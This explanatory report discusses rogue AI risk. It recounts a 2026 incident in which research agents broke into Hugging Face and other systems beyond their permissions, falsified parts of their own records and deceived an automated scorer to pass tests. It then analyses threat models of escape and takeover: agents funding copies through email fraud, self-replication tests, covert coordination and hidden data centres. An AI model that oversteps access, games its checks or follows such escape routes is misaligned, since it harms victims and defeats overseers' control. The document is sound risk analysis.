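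Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with its public models or datasets. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed linked to the hacking exercises. In November, the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf said the agents had stolen no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the company had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, but Hugging Face's July statement mentions only the compromised machines.

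The attack harmed an institution, but at the lower end of the second level, because the company kept running. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A malicious group with the same access could have tried to destroy the company's data or corrupt the models that other people download from it.

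Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort alerts, connected several suspicious signals, and its security staff saw a large number of simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. Open weights helped the victim in this case. When the company tried to study the attack, commercial AI models refused to process records full of attack code, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers.

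OpenAI had more evidence but took longer to understand it. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were again exchanging messages, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the software service and caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the service, but Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents recreated their board two days later by a different route.

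On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe. It connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after another alert. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI had seen warnings for about two months without understanding them, as the SEC had for sixteen years with Madoff.

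### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process shut them down before they had finished. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The shutdown was apparently unrelated to efforts to stop the attack, but it may have done as much to end it as those efforts did.

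OpenAI halted the exercises on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It could do this because it had not released the model's weights.

Shutting down agents also doesn't remove what they leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator control of the software service. An organisation of short-lived copies can keep going if each generation leaves notes for the next, as the board's founder did for the coordinator.

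### What the investigators could check

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, but it agreed on the seven questions with the investigators. Six closely match questions the investigators had published earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the exercises had contributed to the misconduct. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they point it out. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say they knew their report could discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

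The investigators could not question the research model that led the attack. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They may have made the attackers look more impressive or better coordinated than they were, and the investigators could not rule out that Sol had lied. The investigators also found that attackers had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of transcripts, always as small tests, but they might have missed more careful falsification.

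The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motives, because the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts also support the main facts of the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the agents' prompt, so readers can't judge for themselves how clearly the prompt ruled out what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions plainly limited the agents to the intended flaw.

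### How close was this to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, gave her personal view the same week. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. The typical cheating that developers had reported six months earlier was a single agent editing the tests it was supposed to pass. Compared with that, she felt the attack on Hugging Face was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

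Cotra was judging how the agents were inclined to behave: how many cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their projects were, and how willing they were to deceive. She argued that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try hard to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, running copies that the company did not know about. She thought the most advanced agents would probably be able to do this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The hidden copies could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they could gain control of the company, and then seize power from governments and armies that had come to depend on its models. She did not predict that all this would happen within six months.

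OpenAI's interpretation is much less alarming. It calls the attack an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible exercises, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their tasks. In preliminary experiments, giving the agents the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial coding product cut their tendency to break into forbidden systems by more than 99%. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* likewise treats the attack as a case of reward hacking, the long-known habit of taking a shortcut to a reward. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the techniques were ordinary and only the autonomy was new. It also advised readers to treat claims about the model's power as marketing until they were corroborated. Later investigations have partly corroborated them.

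The agents' own behaviour is better evidence against Cotra's estimate than any of these arguments. They were only trying to pass a test. Some gave up their runs to do so, so they don't seem to have valued their own survival much. They made little effort to hide from people. More than a thousand of them worked for days without discovering that the check they feared did not exist. A group that makes such a basic mistake would probably struggle to run a secret operation for months.

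Still, the attack doesn't seem to have been an outlier. OpenAI's own report traces the first message board to May, when agents were trying to find missing files for ordinary training tasks. Cotra also has a good answer to the point about hiding, which is that the agents worked hard to deceive an automatic scorer and could try similar things on human investigators if they had a reason to fear them.

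The later steps in her story have much less support. The closest thing to a hidden operation was the break-in of 19 July, when agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems, and an alert exposed the activity the same day. Nothing in the incident shows that agents could keep such an operation going, let alone take over a company or a state from inside. Outside the company, they would also have to pay for their own computers. "Halfway" seems too high for takeover as a whole, though it may fairly describe how ready these agents were to cooperate and deceive.

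### Other intrusions in 2026

The table lists other cases from 2026 in which AI agents went where they had no permission to go. Most come from OpenAI's technical report. The UK case is the one AISI described, and the September case is an allegation in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

| System and start date | Target | Known harm | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, 26 June | OpenAI's own software service | Agents gained administrator control and caused an outage | First alert after 1 day; full discovery after 9 |
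| OpenAI agents, 9 July | A customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service | Agents took over the application and used it as a base; Modal's platform was unaffected | About 4 days |
| OpenAI agents, 9 July | A user's account at an unnamed storage company | Agents stored stolen credentials there; no wider effect found | About 11 days |
| A second unreleased OpenAI model, 19 July | OpenAI's research systems | Agents gained administrator control, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems | Same day |
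| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK test, 25 July | Software maintainers and other outsiders | None found | 3 days |
| An unreleased OpenAI model, 20 September | An outside chatbot | None reported | Minutes, but the run continued for two hours |

Discovery took anywhere from minutes to eleven days. Even in the fastest case, according to California, the alert did not automatically stop the run, which continued until human reviewers stepped in. A fast alert that a person still has to act on is of limited use against agents that can spread through a company's systems in half a day, as they did at Hugging Face.

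OpenAI appears in every row partly because it has published so much about its own failures. Anthropic's tests also led to four incidents. California's complaint, filed on 16 November, names further targets of OpenAI's agents, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. Not all of the cases were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims.

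## Rogue AIs that pay their own way: METR's replication model

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on chips that OpenAI paid for, so OpenAI could switch them all off. Agents that had left their developer would be harder to stop, but they would have to pay for their own chips. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, a METR post from November 2024, describes how AI agents that nobody controls might do this. They would earn money, spend it on chips and use the chips to run more copies, which would earn more money.

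### An economy of copies

Google DeepMind and other researchers had proposed a similar loop in 2023 under the name "self-proliferation", according to Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. For the loop to start, a model has to leave its developer's control, whether somebody publishes it, somebody steals it, or it copies itself out. Its agents then need an income, a supplier of chips, and the skill to install themselves on new machines. They also have to keep those machines while banks and police try to shut the agents down. Full escape was still hypothetical in October 2026, despite the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, as Sourbut (2026) notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*.

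METR looked for a step that would reliably stop such agents and found no decisive barrier. Even so, several lesser barriers could together stop most attempts. If the agents had to clear five independent barriers and had a 60% chance at each, they would clear all five only about 8% of the time.

In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that fund themselves, the basic economic condition is that expected revenue must cover running costs. Suppose a population of agents spends everything it earns on renting chips for the next month, and each chip earns k times its rent. The number of chips then multiplies by k every month. If k is 1.2, ten chips become 8,600 in about three years. If k is 2, the same growth takes ten months. If k is 0.9, the population dies out, however many chips it started with.

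But k will fall as the population grows, because the copies compete for the same victims. Growth stops when k reaches 1, and the population's final size depends on how much money the agents can take in total.

### From fraud to chips

METR's main example of how a rogue AI could earn money was business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a manager or supplier by email to trick a company into sending money to the wrong account. METR calculated that capturing 5% of this market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

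The latest American figures give a smaller sum. IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, puts losses from this fraud at $3 billion in 2025, and 5% of that is $150 million. But the FBI counts only crimes reported to it, and CyberScoop points out that an unknown number of victims never report the crime. The worldwide market could therefore be large enough for METR's estimate.

At $2 an hour, an H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip, costs $17,520 a year to rent, so $150 million would rent about 8,600 of them, a little short of the 10,000 METR had used for scale. But $2 is now a low price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly rate on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide published by the rental marketplace Akash, gives a range of about $2 to $12 for rental without a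 long contract and cites a market median of $3.39.

| Price per chip-hour | Chips that $150 million rents for a year | Share of the $3 billion needed for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | 10,100 | 5.0% |
| $2.00 (low end without a contract, 2026) | 8,600 | 5.8% |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | 7,300 | 6.9% |
| $3.39 (market median, 2026) | 5,100 | 9.9% |

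These figures assume that every stolen dollar pays for chips. But banks would recover some payments, and anyone who helped to move the money would want a share. If half the money were lost this way, the agents could rent only half as many chips unless they stole twice as much. Even with enough money, they may not find chips to rent. SemiAnalysis found that chips available without a contract had sold out in early 2026, and a supplier with a queue of customers can easily turn away one that seems strange.

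The number of copies depends on the size of the model. Qwen3.5-122B, a fairly capable open-weight model, runs on two H100s, so 8,600 chips would hold 4,300 installations of it. Each installation can work on many tasks at once, and if each ran twenty copies, there would be 86,000 copies in total. A much larger model might take up 10 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so such a model would need at least 125 chips, and only about 70 installations would fit. With 300 copies on each, there would be roughly 20,000 copies. The twenty and the 300 are guesses, but tens of thousands of copies seems a reasonable estimate.

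The theft itself would do little damage by national standards. The $150 million stolen each year would be about an eighth of the most Madoff could have cost his clients annually, and less than 1% of the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025, which CyberScoop puts at around $21 billion. Each victim would suffer, and a small company might close, but this many rogue agents could support themselves by theft without much changing a country's crime statistics, which would also make them harder to find.

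### Can agents earn their keep?

Some AI agents already have to pay for their own computing power, on a platform called iLands. *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*, an article in the Swedish business newspaper Dagens PS, reports that 173 of them were dormant in September 2026 because they had run out of money. One called Wren offered a local newspaper on Long Island a 700-word article for $75. By the end of September it had earned nothing and had enough money left for five more days of computing. Another had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20.

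iLands says it had more than 89,000 agents in early October, so 173 failures is not many, but the count does not tell us how many of the others support themselves. These agents were also looking for honest work, whereas METR's would steal. Claude Opus 5 did better in the vending simulation, with a profit of about $10,700 in a year. That would not rent one H100 for the year, though a shopkeeping agent needs only a fraction of a chip.

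In late 2025, METR forecast that rogue replication was very unlikely for agents developed up to about April 2026. The forecast appeared in METR's evaluation of an OpenAI model, and OpenAI had the right to approve the evaluation before publication. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, and a rogue agent would have to work far more reliably than that while police and fraud investigators were looking for it. The forecast has now expired. The reasoning behind it still seems sound, but how long it remains reassuring depends on how quickly agents become reliable.

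### Tests of copying

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests of the separate skills an agent would need, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The models were best at getting money and computing power, the steps that METR's budget concerns, and worse at the later steps of installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. But AISI used simplified versions of each task and thought the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate outside the laboratory, or that it would try to.

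An AI that can do each step of self-replication separately may still fail to complete them in sequence, so the non-profit Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server and set up a working AI model there, along with the software that lets it act as an agent. The researchers had built the servers with a deliberate weakness and no defences.

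| Model | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 33% |

Refusals greatly lowered the success rates of some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7% of all its attempts. But refusals offer little protection when a model has open weights, because anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

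Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, but the lag was short on this task. By May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B had matched a GPT model released in March, and Qwen3.5-122B had done about as well as the Opus model from November 2025. Opus 4.6 was still far ahead of both. The two open models are also cheap to run. Air and colleagues put the cost at $5 to $8 an hour for the larger model and $1 to $2 for the smaller one. The smaller model needs only one A100, an older chip.

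In another experiment, the researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, which was running on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and that copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened.

A population of copies grows if each copy makes more than one other before somebody removes it. With a 19% success rate, a copy would need about six attempts to do that. A successful attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite an estimate that companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. On servers as poorly protected as those in the test, the copies would spread much faster than anyone could respond. But few servers on the open internet have chips that can run these models, and fewer still are so poorly protected. The researchers gave their agents the address of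 each target, and they think finding suitable servers would probably be the main obstacle in practice.

The closed models in the test had no access to their own weights, so they could not copy themselves and installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. An agent that replicates this way can pass on its instructions, but not the dispositions it acquired in training. If a rogue Claude spread by installing Qwen models, they might not share its goal. The same problem would arise whenever a rogue population upgraded to a better open-weight model.

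An agent that can run on stolen computers doesn't need METR's budget, since k is very high when chips cost nothing. Anthropic published related experiments in October 2026. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate tasks and had replicated across a simplified test network, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic suggested that the models could pool the computing power of cheap hijacked devices, and might be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

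Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work interesting but saw in it "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He has reason to be sceptical, since running a small model on cheap devices falls far short of running tens of thousands of capable agents. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University was more cautious, and thought the chance of AI models spreading this way was not zero but that nobody yet knew how high it was.

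### Banks, rival criminals and defenders

Banks can freeze accounts, reverse payments and ask customers to prove who they are. If they became much better at this, they would cut the agents' income and could push k below 1. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that cryptocurrency weakens this control because no central authority can stop or reverse a payment. The exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money still have some control, and the issuers of some digital coins can freeze those coins, though criminals sometimes get past both controls.

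Irreversible payments are also dangerous for the agent. Marino and Juels describe one agent that meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000, and another that an attacker tricked into sending away $100,000. A bank might have helped the owners of these agents, but a rogue agent that made such a mistake could lose a month's rent for thousands of chips and have no one to ask for help.

Human criminals are a more serious obstacle than METR's 5% suggests. They already use AI, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports that Americans lost nearly $893 million to AI-enabled fraud in 2025. That is about six times what the rogue agents in the budget would take. A human gang can run the same open-weight model on the same chips, and its members can also walk into a bank. Rogue agents could spend all their profits on growth, while human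 fraudsters usually spend some on themselves. It is hard to say whether this advantage would make up for having no body or legal identity. To the extent that rogue agents took business from human gangs, the victims would be little worse off.

Defenders have AI too, as Hugging Face did, and usually more of it. Large companies and banks can also use newer models than a rogue population could easily get. But the agents can choose their victims, and a small firm may have no such protection.

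The agents have to pay for their rented chips every hour, so a month without income could shut them down. A human gang is less fragile in this respect, because members under investigation can stop stealing for a year and take ordinary jobs. An email filter trained to recognise the copies' shared style could cut off the whole population's income at once. The agents could store themselves as files and wait, but something would then have to restart them. They could also buy chips instead of renting, which would require a building, electricity and people to look after the machines.

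### Would it matter if they survived?

METR's researchers disagreed about whether a rogue population would ever reach a dangerous size, and METR gave the threat a lower priority. Even so, its late-2025 evaluation still treated rogue replication as one of two main routes to a takeover. AI developers have also relaxed their rules. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards in its safety policy, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. Both companies' changes seem odd given the success rates in Palisade's tests, and Anthropic's seem odder because its own researchers were warning about replication before the end of 2026.

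In internet forum debates about such agents, both sides accept that police will struggle to stop the frauds. The sceptics think governments could still stop the agents from paying for computing power, and say that a larger population is easier to detect and therefore easier to shut down. Those who worry more reply that chips are scattered around the world and that many sellers ask buyers few questions. One participant had rented 24 H100s the week before without having to prove his identity. The more worried side also compares the agents to insurgents and networks of hackers, which governments have often failed to eliminate completely despite great effort.

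But people who take this threat seriously claim only that human-level rogue AIs would be hard to wipe out. They don't expect the agents to obtain 5% of the world's chips, or to keep up with companies that own far more. They also don't think these skills alone would let the agents take over or cause great damage. To do that, the agents would need much greater abilities, many more resources, or a position of trust in an institution such as an army.

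This seems right for an indifferent agent that steals only to pay its rent. It is less reassuring about a malicious one, which could use its tens of thousands of copies to break into hospitals instead of defrauding companies. But copies attacking hospitals would not be earning money, and the agent would still owe rent while waiting for a chance at one large attack. If its income only just covered the rent, it would have little left to fund attacks or a long wait, so the danger grows with its surplus income as well as the number of copies.

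Rogue agents could also do harm by making other disasters harder to prevent. If governments agreed to slow down AI development, they could inspect the large companies, but they would also have to find thousands of scattered copies that had not agreed to the slowdown. One forum participant guessed that capable AIs at large would make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Others replied that governments able to enforce a slowdown could probably restrict the agents' chips as well.

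An AI that stays with its developer may be more dangerous than one that leaves, because it can use the developer's hardware for free and may already have access to important systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments at that time, but probably could not have kept them running through a serious investigation.

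## A population of human-level AIs: Karnofsky's argument

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no cleverer than people could take over if there were enough of them. He considers a population thousands of times larger than METR's rogue agents, which would number in the tens of thousands and run outside the company that made them. Most of Karnofsky's AIs would work inside ordinary companies with the owners' approval. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, note that he is married to the president of Anthropic, which gives him both a conflict of interest and a close view of the industry.

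### The premises

Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. He leaves the reason for other posts and considers only whether the AIs would succeed. He counts humanity as defeated if the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

Each AI in Karnofsky's argument need only be as clever as a capable person and able to do whatever someone can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more compute than running it, so a developer that has just trained one has enough chips to run an enormous number of copies. The copies could earn money as scientists, programmers and traders and spend it on more chips. They could also find ways to run more copies on each chip, and Karnofsky thinks there might soon be billions. They could gain human allies through money, promises, lies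 or threats. He concludes that if a population of that size coordinated against humanity, it could win.

People often object that AIs have no bodies. Karnofsky replies that we would worry about a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He is right that AIs could hire people who have bodies, but the comparison leaves out humanity's main advantage, which is that AI copies run in buildings that humans own, guard and supply with electricity, while people on another planet would have their own farms and power stations.

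### How many copies?

The number of copies that the training compute could run for a year is

copies = training compute ÷ (running compute per second × 31.5 million)

where 31.5 million is the number of seconds in a year. In his notes, Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for training and 10¹⁴ per second for each copy. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 317 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the US armed forces, reserves included.

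He took these inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who later helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He assumed that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in her central estimate, and that training takes about ten times the compute she expected to be available in 2036, the year he chose for his example. Using her figures for both gives about 3 million copies. Karnofsky points out that her central estimates for training compute would give more copies than his, but later.

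The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used far fewer than 10³⁰ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶. If each copy needs the same computing power to run as before, the formula gives about 160,000 copies. This equals the workforce of a large technology company, or about one copy for every 31,000 people of working age.

The 2,000-fold difference between the two results comes entirely from the training compute. Karnofsky assumed that training human-level AI would take an enormous amount of compute, so its developer would own an enormous number of chips. The sooner human-level AI arrives and the less compute its training takes, the smaller its first population will be. His estimate of hundreds of millions therefore doesn't apply if human-level AI arrives next year.

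However, training compute has become a poor guide to how many copies a developer can run, because developers now buy a lot of hardware just to serve customers. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models, which could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. By Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs, that is enough to run 1.2 million copies around the clock.

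Epoch AI instead counted the text that the models produce. It estimated that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often a word), and that a person thinks through about 240,000 in an eight-hour day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 80 million "digital workers". But on software tasks that METR had timed, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a person's daily work, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and settled on 7 million, with a very wide margin of error.

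| Hardware | Cost of one copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's imagined training run | 10¹⁴ operations per second | 317 million |
| Grok 4's training run | 10¹⁴ operations per second | 160,000 |
| OpenAI's hardware for running models, 2025 | 10¹⁴ operations per second | 1.2 million |
| The same | 10¹⁵ operations per second, an estimate for the human brain | About 100,000 |
| The same | Epoch AI's estimate from text produced | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |

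All but the first row describe hardware that exists, but no AI yet exists that could run on it and match a capable person. Epoch AI's 7 million could do only the tasks that AI could already do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tried six models, including the two that led its index of AI ability, on its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

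Actual counts of agents are much lower. Anthropic reported in 2026 that about 30,000 were running at once on one of its internal platforms, about a fifth of the Grok 4 figure. This count leaves out everything Anthropic's customers were running.

### Closing the gap

Lower running costs could quickly raise the number of copies. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, the same money would run about 2,000 times as many copies after three years. The compute used to train leading language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training run would reach 10³⁰ operations in just under five years. This growth would partly offset the fall in costs, because larger training runs tend to produce models that cost more to run.

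The world's chips may be able to run a population of the size Karnofsky describes before then. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open ones. These figures count everyone's hardware, and one developer would have only part of it.

However, the population could start small, because recent models often get better answers by computing for longer. The first AI to match the best human experts may need so much computing for each task that its developer can afford to run only a few copies until someone makes it cheaper.

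Even with enough money, reaching billions of copies would take time. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent chips almost at once but needs one to two years to build a data centre. A new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five years, by its estimate. AIs that found more efficient ways to use existing chips would avoid this delay, so the rapid growth Karnofsky describes depends mostly on research.

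But adding workers helps less in research than in other kinds of work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling the workers and machines in a factory at least doubles its output, while two research teams may write the same paper, and the second copy adds almost nothing. A hundred million copies of one scientist would tend to have the same ideas, so they would need a good way to divide the work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had only begun to find one.

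Copies can also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. In hours of thought, that equals 50 million people. However, the forecast is about superintelligent AIs, and Karnofsky's argument does not depend on superintelligence.

### Would the copies want the same thing?

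Even 317 million skilled workers are a threat only if they act together. Left-handed people are about a tenth of humanity, serve in every army and manage many power stations. They could probably defeat everyone else if they all worked together, but nobody worries about this because being left-handed doesn't give people a common goal. Karnofsky's case is stronger because copies of one model come from the same training, which could give them all the same harmful goal.

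But copies with identical dispositions can still be rivals. If every copy of a paperclip maximiser wants more paperclips in the world, they share a goal, and none of them cares which copy makes the paperclips. If each copy instead wants a high score for itself, their goals differ, and each will cooperate only while that helps its own score. Current training scores each attempt at a task, so the second kind of goal seems at least as likely. Each agent that attacked Hugging Face wanted to pass its own exercise, and cooperating helped it do so. Such agents might also benefit from taking over a country, if they expected to control their own scores afterwards, but they would have to trust each other to share the result.

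Different instructions can also set copies against each other, as when one Claude model helped to expose another's attack during the UK test. Karnofsky assumes that the copies' common goal is strong enough to override whatever each copy's user has asked for.

When readers asked why AIs with even slightly different goals would cooperate, Karnofsky said there was no clear answer. He thought it reasonably likely that AIs built by very similar methods would have more in common with each other than with humans. This is plausible for copies of one model but less plausible for models from competing developers, which betrayed each other over a few cents a bottle in the vending simulations.

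### Could they plot without being reported?

Karnofsky says little about how the AIs would communicate, beyond noting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. Making contact is probably easier than keeping it secret, since any copy an AI approaches could tell a human.

Suppose that each copy invited to rebel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting the invitation. If 160,000 copies decided independently, the chance that all of them would keep quiet is about one in nine million. In a human conspiracy of that size, someone would almost certainly report it. But copies of one model do not decide independently. If one copy keeps quiet in a given situation, the others probably will too, so the chance of all of them keeping quiet could be much higher, or it could be zero if they are all inclined to report.

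The developer has an advantage here because it can send fake invitations to copies of its own AI and see what they do. A copy that knows about such tests can never be sure that an invitation is real. Still, it is discouraging that no agent on OpenAI's message board warned a human, though some might object more strongly to a plan to overthrow humanity.

### Would they wait for the right moment?

Karnofsky thinks an AI revolt that needed years of preparation would probably produce warning signs, but that people might not stop it. He expects scattered incidents in which AIs steal, lie or break into computers, but he doesn't expect the world to give up AI because of them. Most of the harmful AIs would behave well in the meantime, like a discontented population before a civil war, which can start fighting very quickly once it sees a chance of winning.

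His prediction about incidents has held up well. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to stop using one model, while companies kept deploying others. But one of his readers pointed out that humans can also start fighting quickly. A civil war divides people with competing interests, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and has a reason to fight it. The reader added that humanity's record of coordinating on global problems is far from flawless.

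Patience also makes little sense for a copy that its developer will soon replace, unless its successors will have the same goal. The copy can't easily ensure this, because the developer chooses how to train the next model. Patience also works only if every copy is patient, since one that acts too soon puts the developer on guard against the rest.

The agents seen misbehaving in 2026 were mostly impatient. They took large risks for small gains, and several left obvious traces. This is good evidence about those agents but weaker evidence that no patient ones exist, because an AI waiting for a better opportunity would look well behaved.

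### A place that nobody can switch off

The simplest defence against disembodied AIs is to cut their power. Karnofsky thinks this would make a takeover harder but should not reassure us much. The AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers, build machines and make plans without interference.

He suggests several ways the AIs could get a headquarters. Human allies could buy land and rent servers in their own names, so that everything looked like a normal business. The AIs might secretly use a company's own data centre while seeming to work for it. If they already operated drones and other weapons, they could defend some territory or offer their help to a government in exchange for protection. He thinks countries might hesitate to attack a headquarters that had weapons and human supporters, as they hesitate to attack many small states today. People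 could switch off the AIs elsewhere that helped it, but they would then lose the use of their own servers and robots.

The difficulty is that the data centre would have to be very large. Epoch AI describes one in New Carlisle, shared by Amazon and Anthropic, with computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. It draws about 1.1 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor, and cost $35 billion. If its chips worked as efficiently as those in the estimate for OpenAI, and each copy needed as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, it could run about 1.7 million copies. Running all 317 million copies would take roughly 190 such sites. A secret site with 1% of its capacity would run about 17,000 copies and use as much electricity as thousands of homes.

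So with present hardware, a hidden headquarters could probably hold a useful staff of planners, but not a population comparable to humanity's. If efficiency improved 13-fold each year, the small site could hold almost 3 million copies after two years. Until then, most of the population would have to stay in data centres whose owners know where they are. To shut the machines down, those owners would need to recognise the threat and be willing to lose a great deal of money.

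### A critic's version of 2036

One critic, who describes himself as a non-specialist, tried to turn Karnofsky's example into a detailed story of the world in 2036 and found several parts missing. He thinks the conclusion is plausible, but he also thinks Karnofsky doesn't support the claim of hundreds of millions of copies very well and doesn't need it.

**Management.** The critic imagines the head of a commodity trading firm who suddenly receives a million new employees. Somebody has to write their job descriptions, decide who reports to whom, and stop them from getting in each other's way. A million drones watching a city might be simpler to organise than a thousand office workers. He concedes that AIs could manage other AIs, and that companies would have years to prepare. So far, AI managers have done poorly in Anthropic's shop and better on OpenAI's message board.

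Good ideas take time to turn into money or weapons. Someone has to build prototypes, find parts, run trials and satisfy regulators. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, but the critic expects the first developer to keep its lead for only six months to two years. This objection repeats Pinker's point about experiments and factories, and it applies to the AIs' military plans as well as their businesses. It applies much less to software and financial trading, which Karnofsky emphasises.

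At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output. The critic therefore expects states to pay for the first human-level AI, and to want it more for surveillance, weapons and control of raw materials than for scientific papers. He imagines the United States and China in a race, each tempted to sabotage the other's project. The country behind would have little time to check that its own AI was safe.

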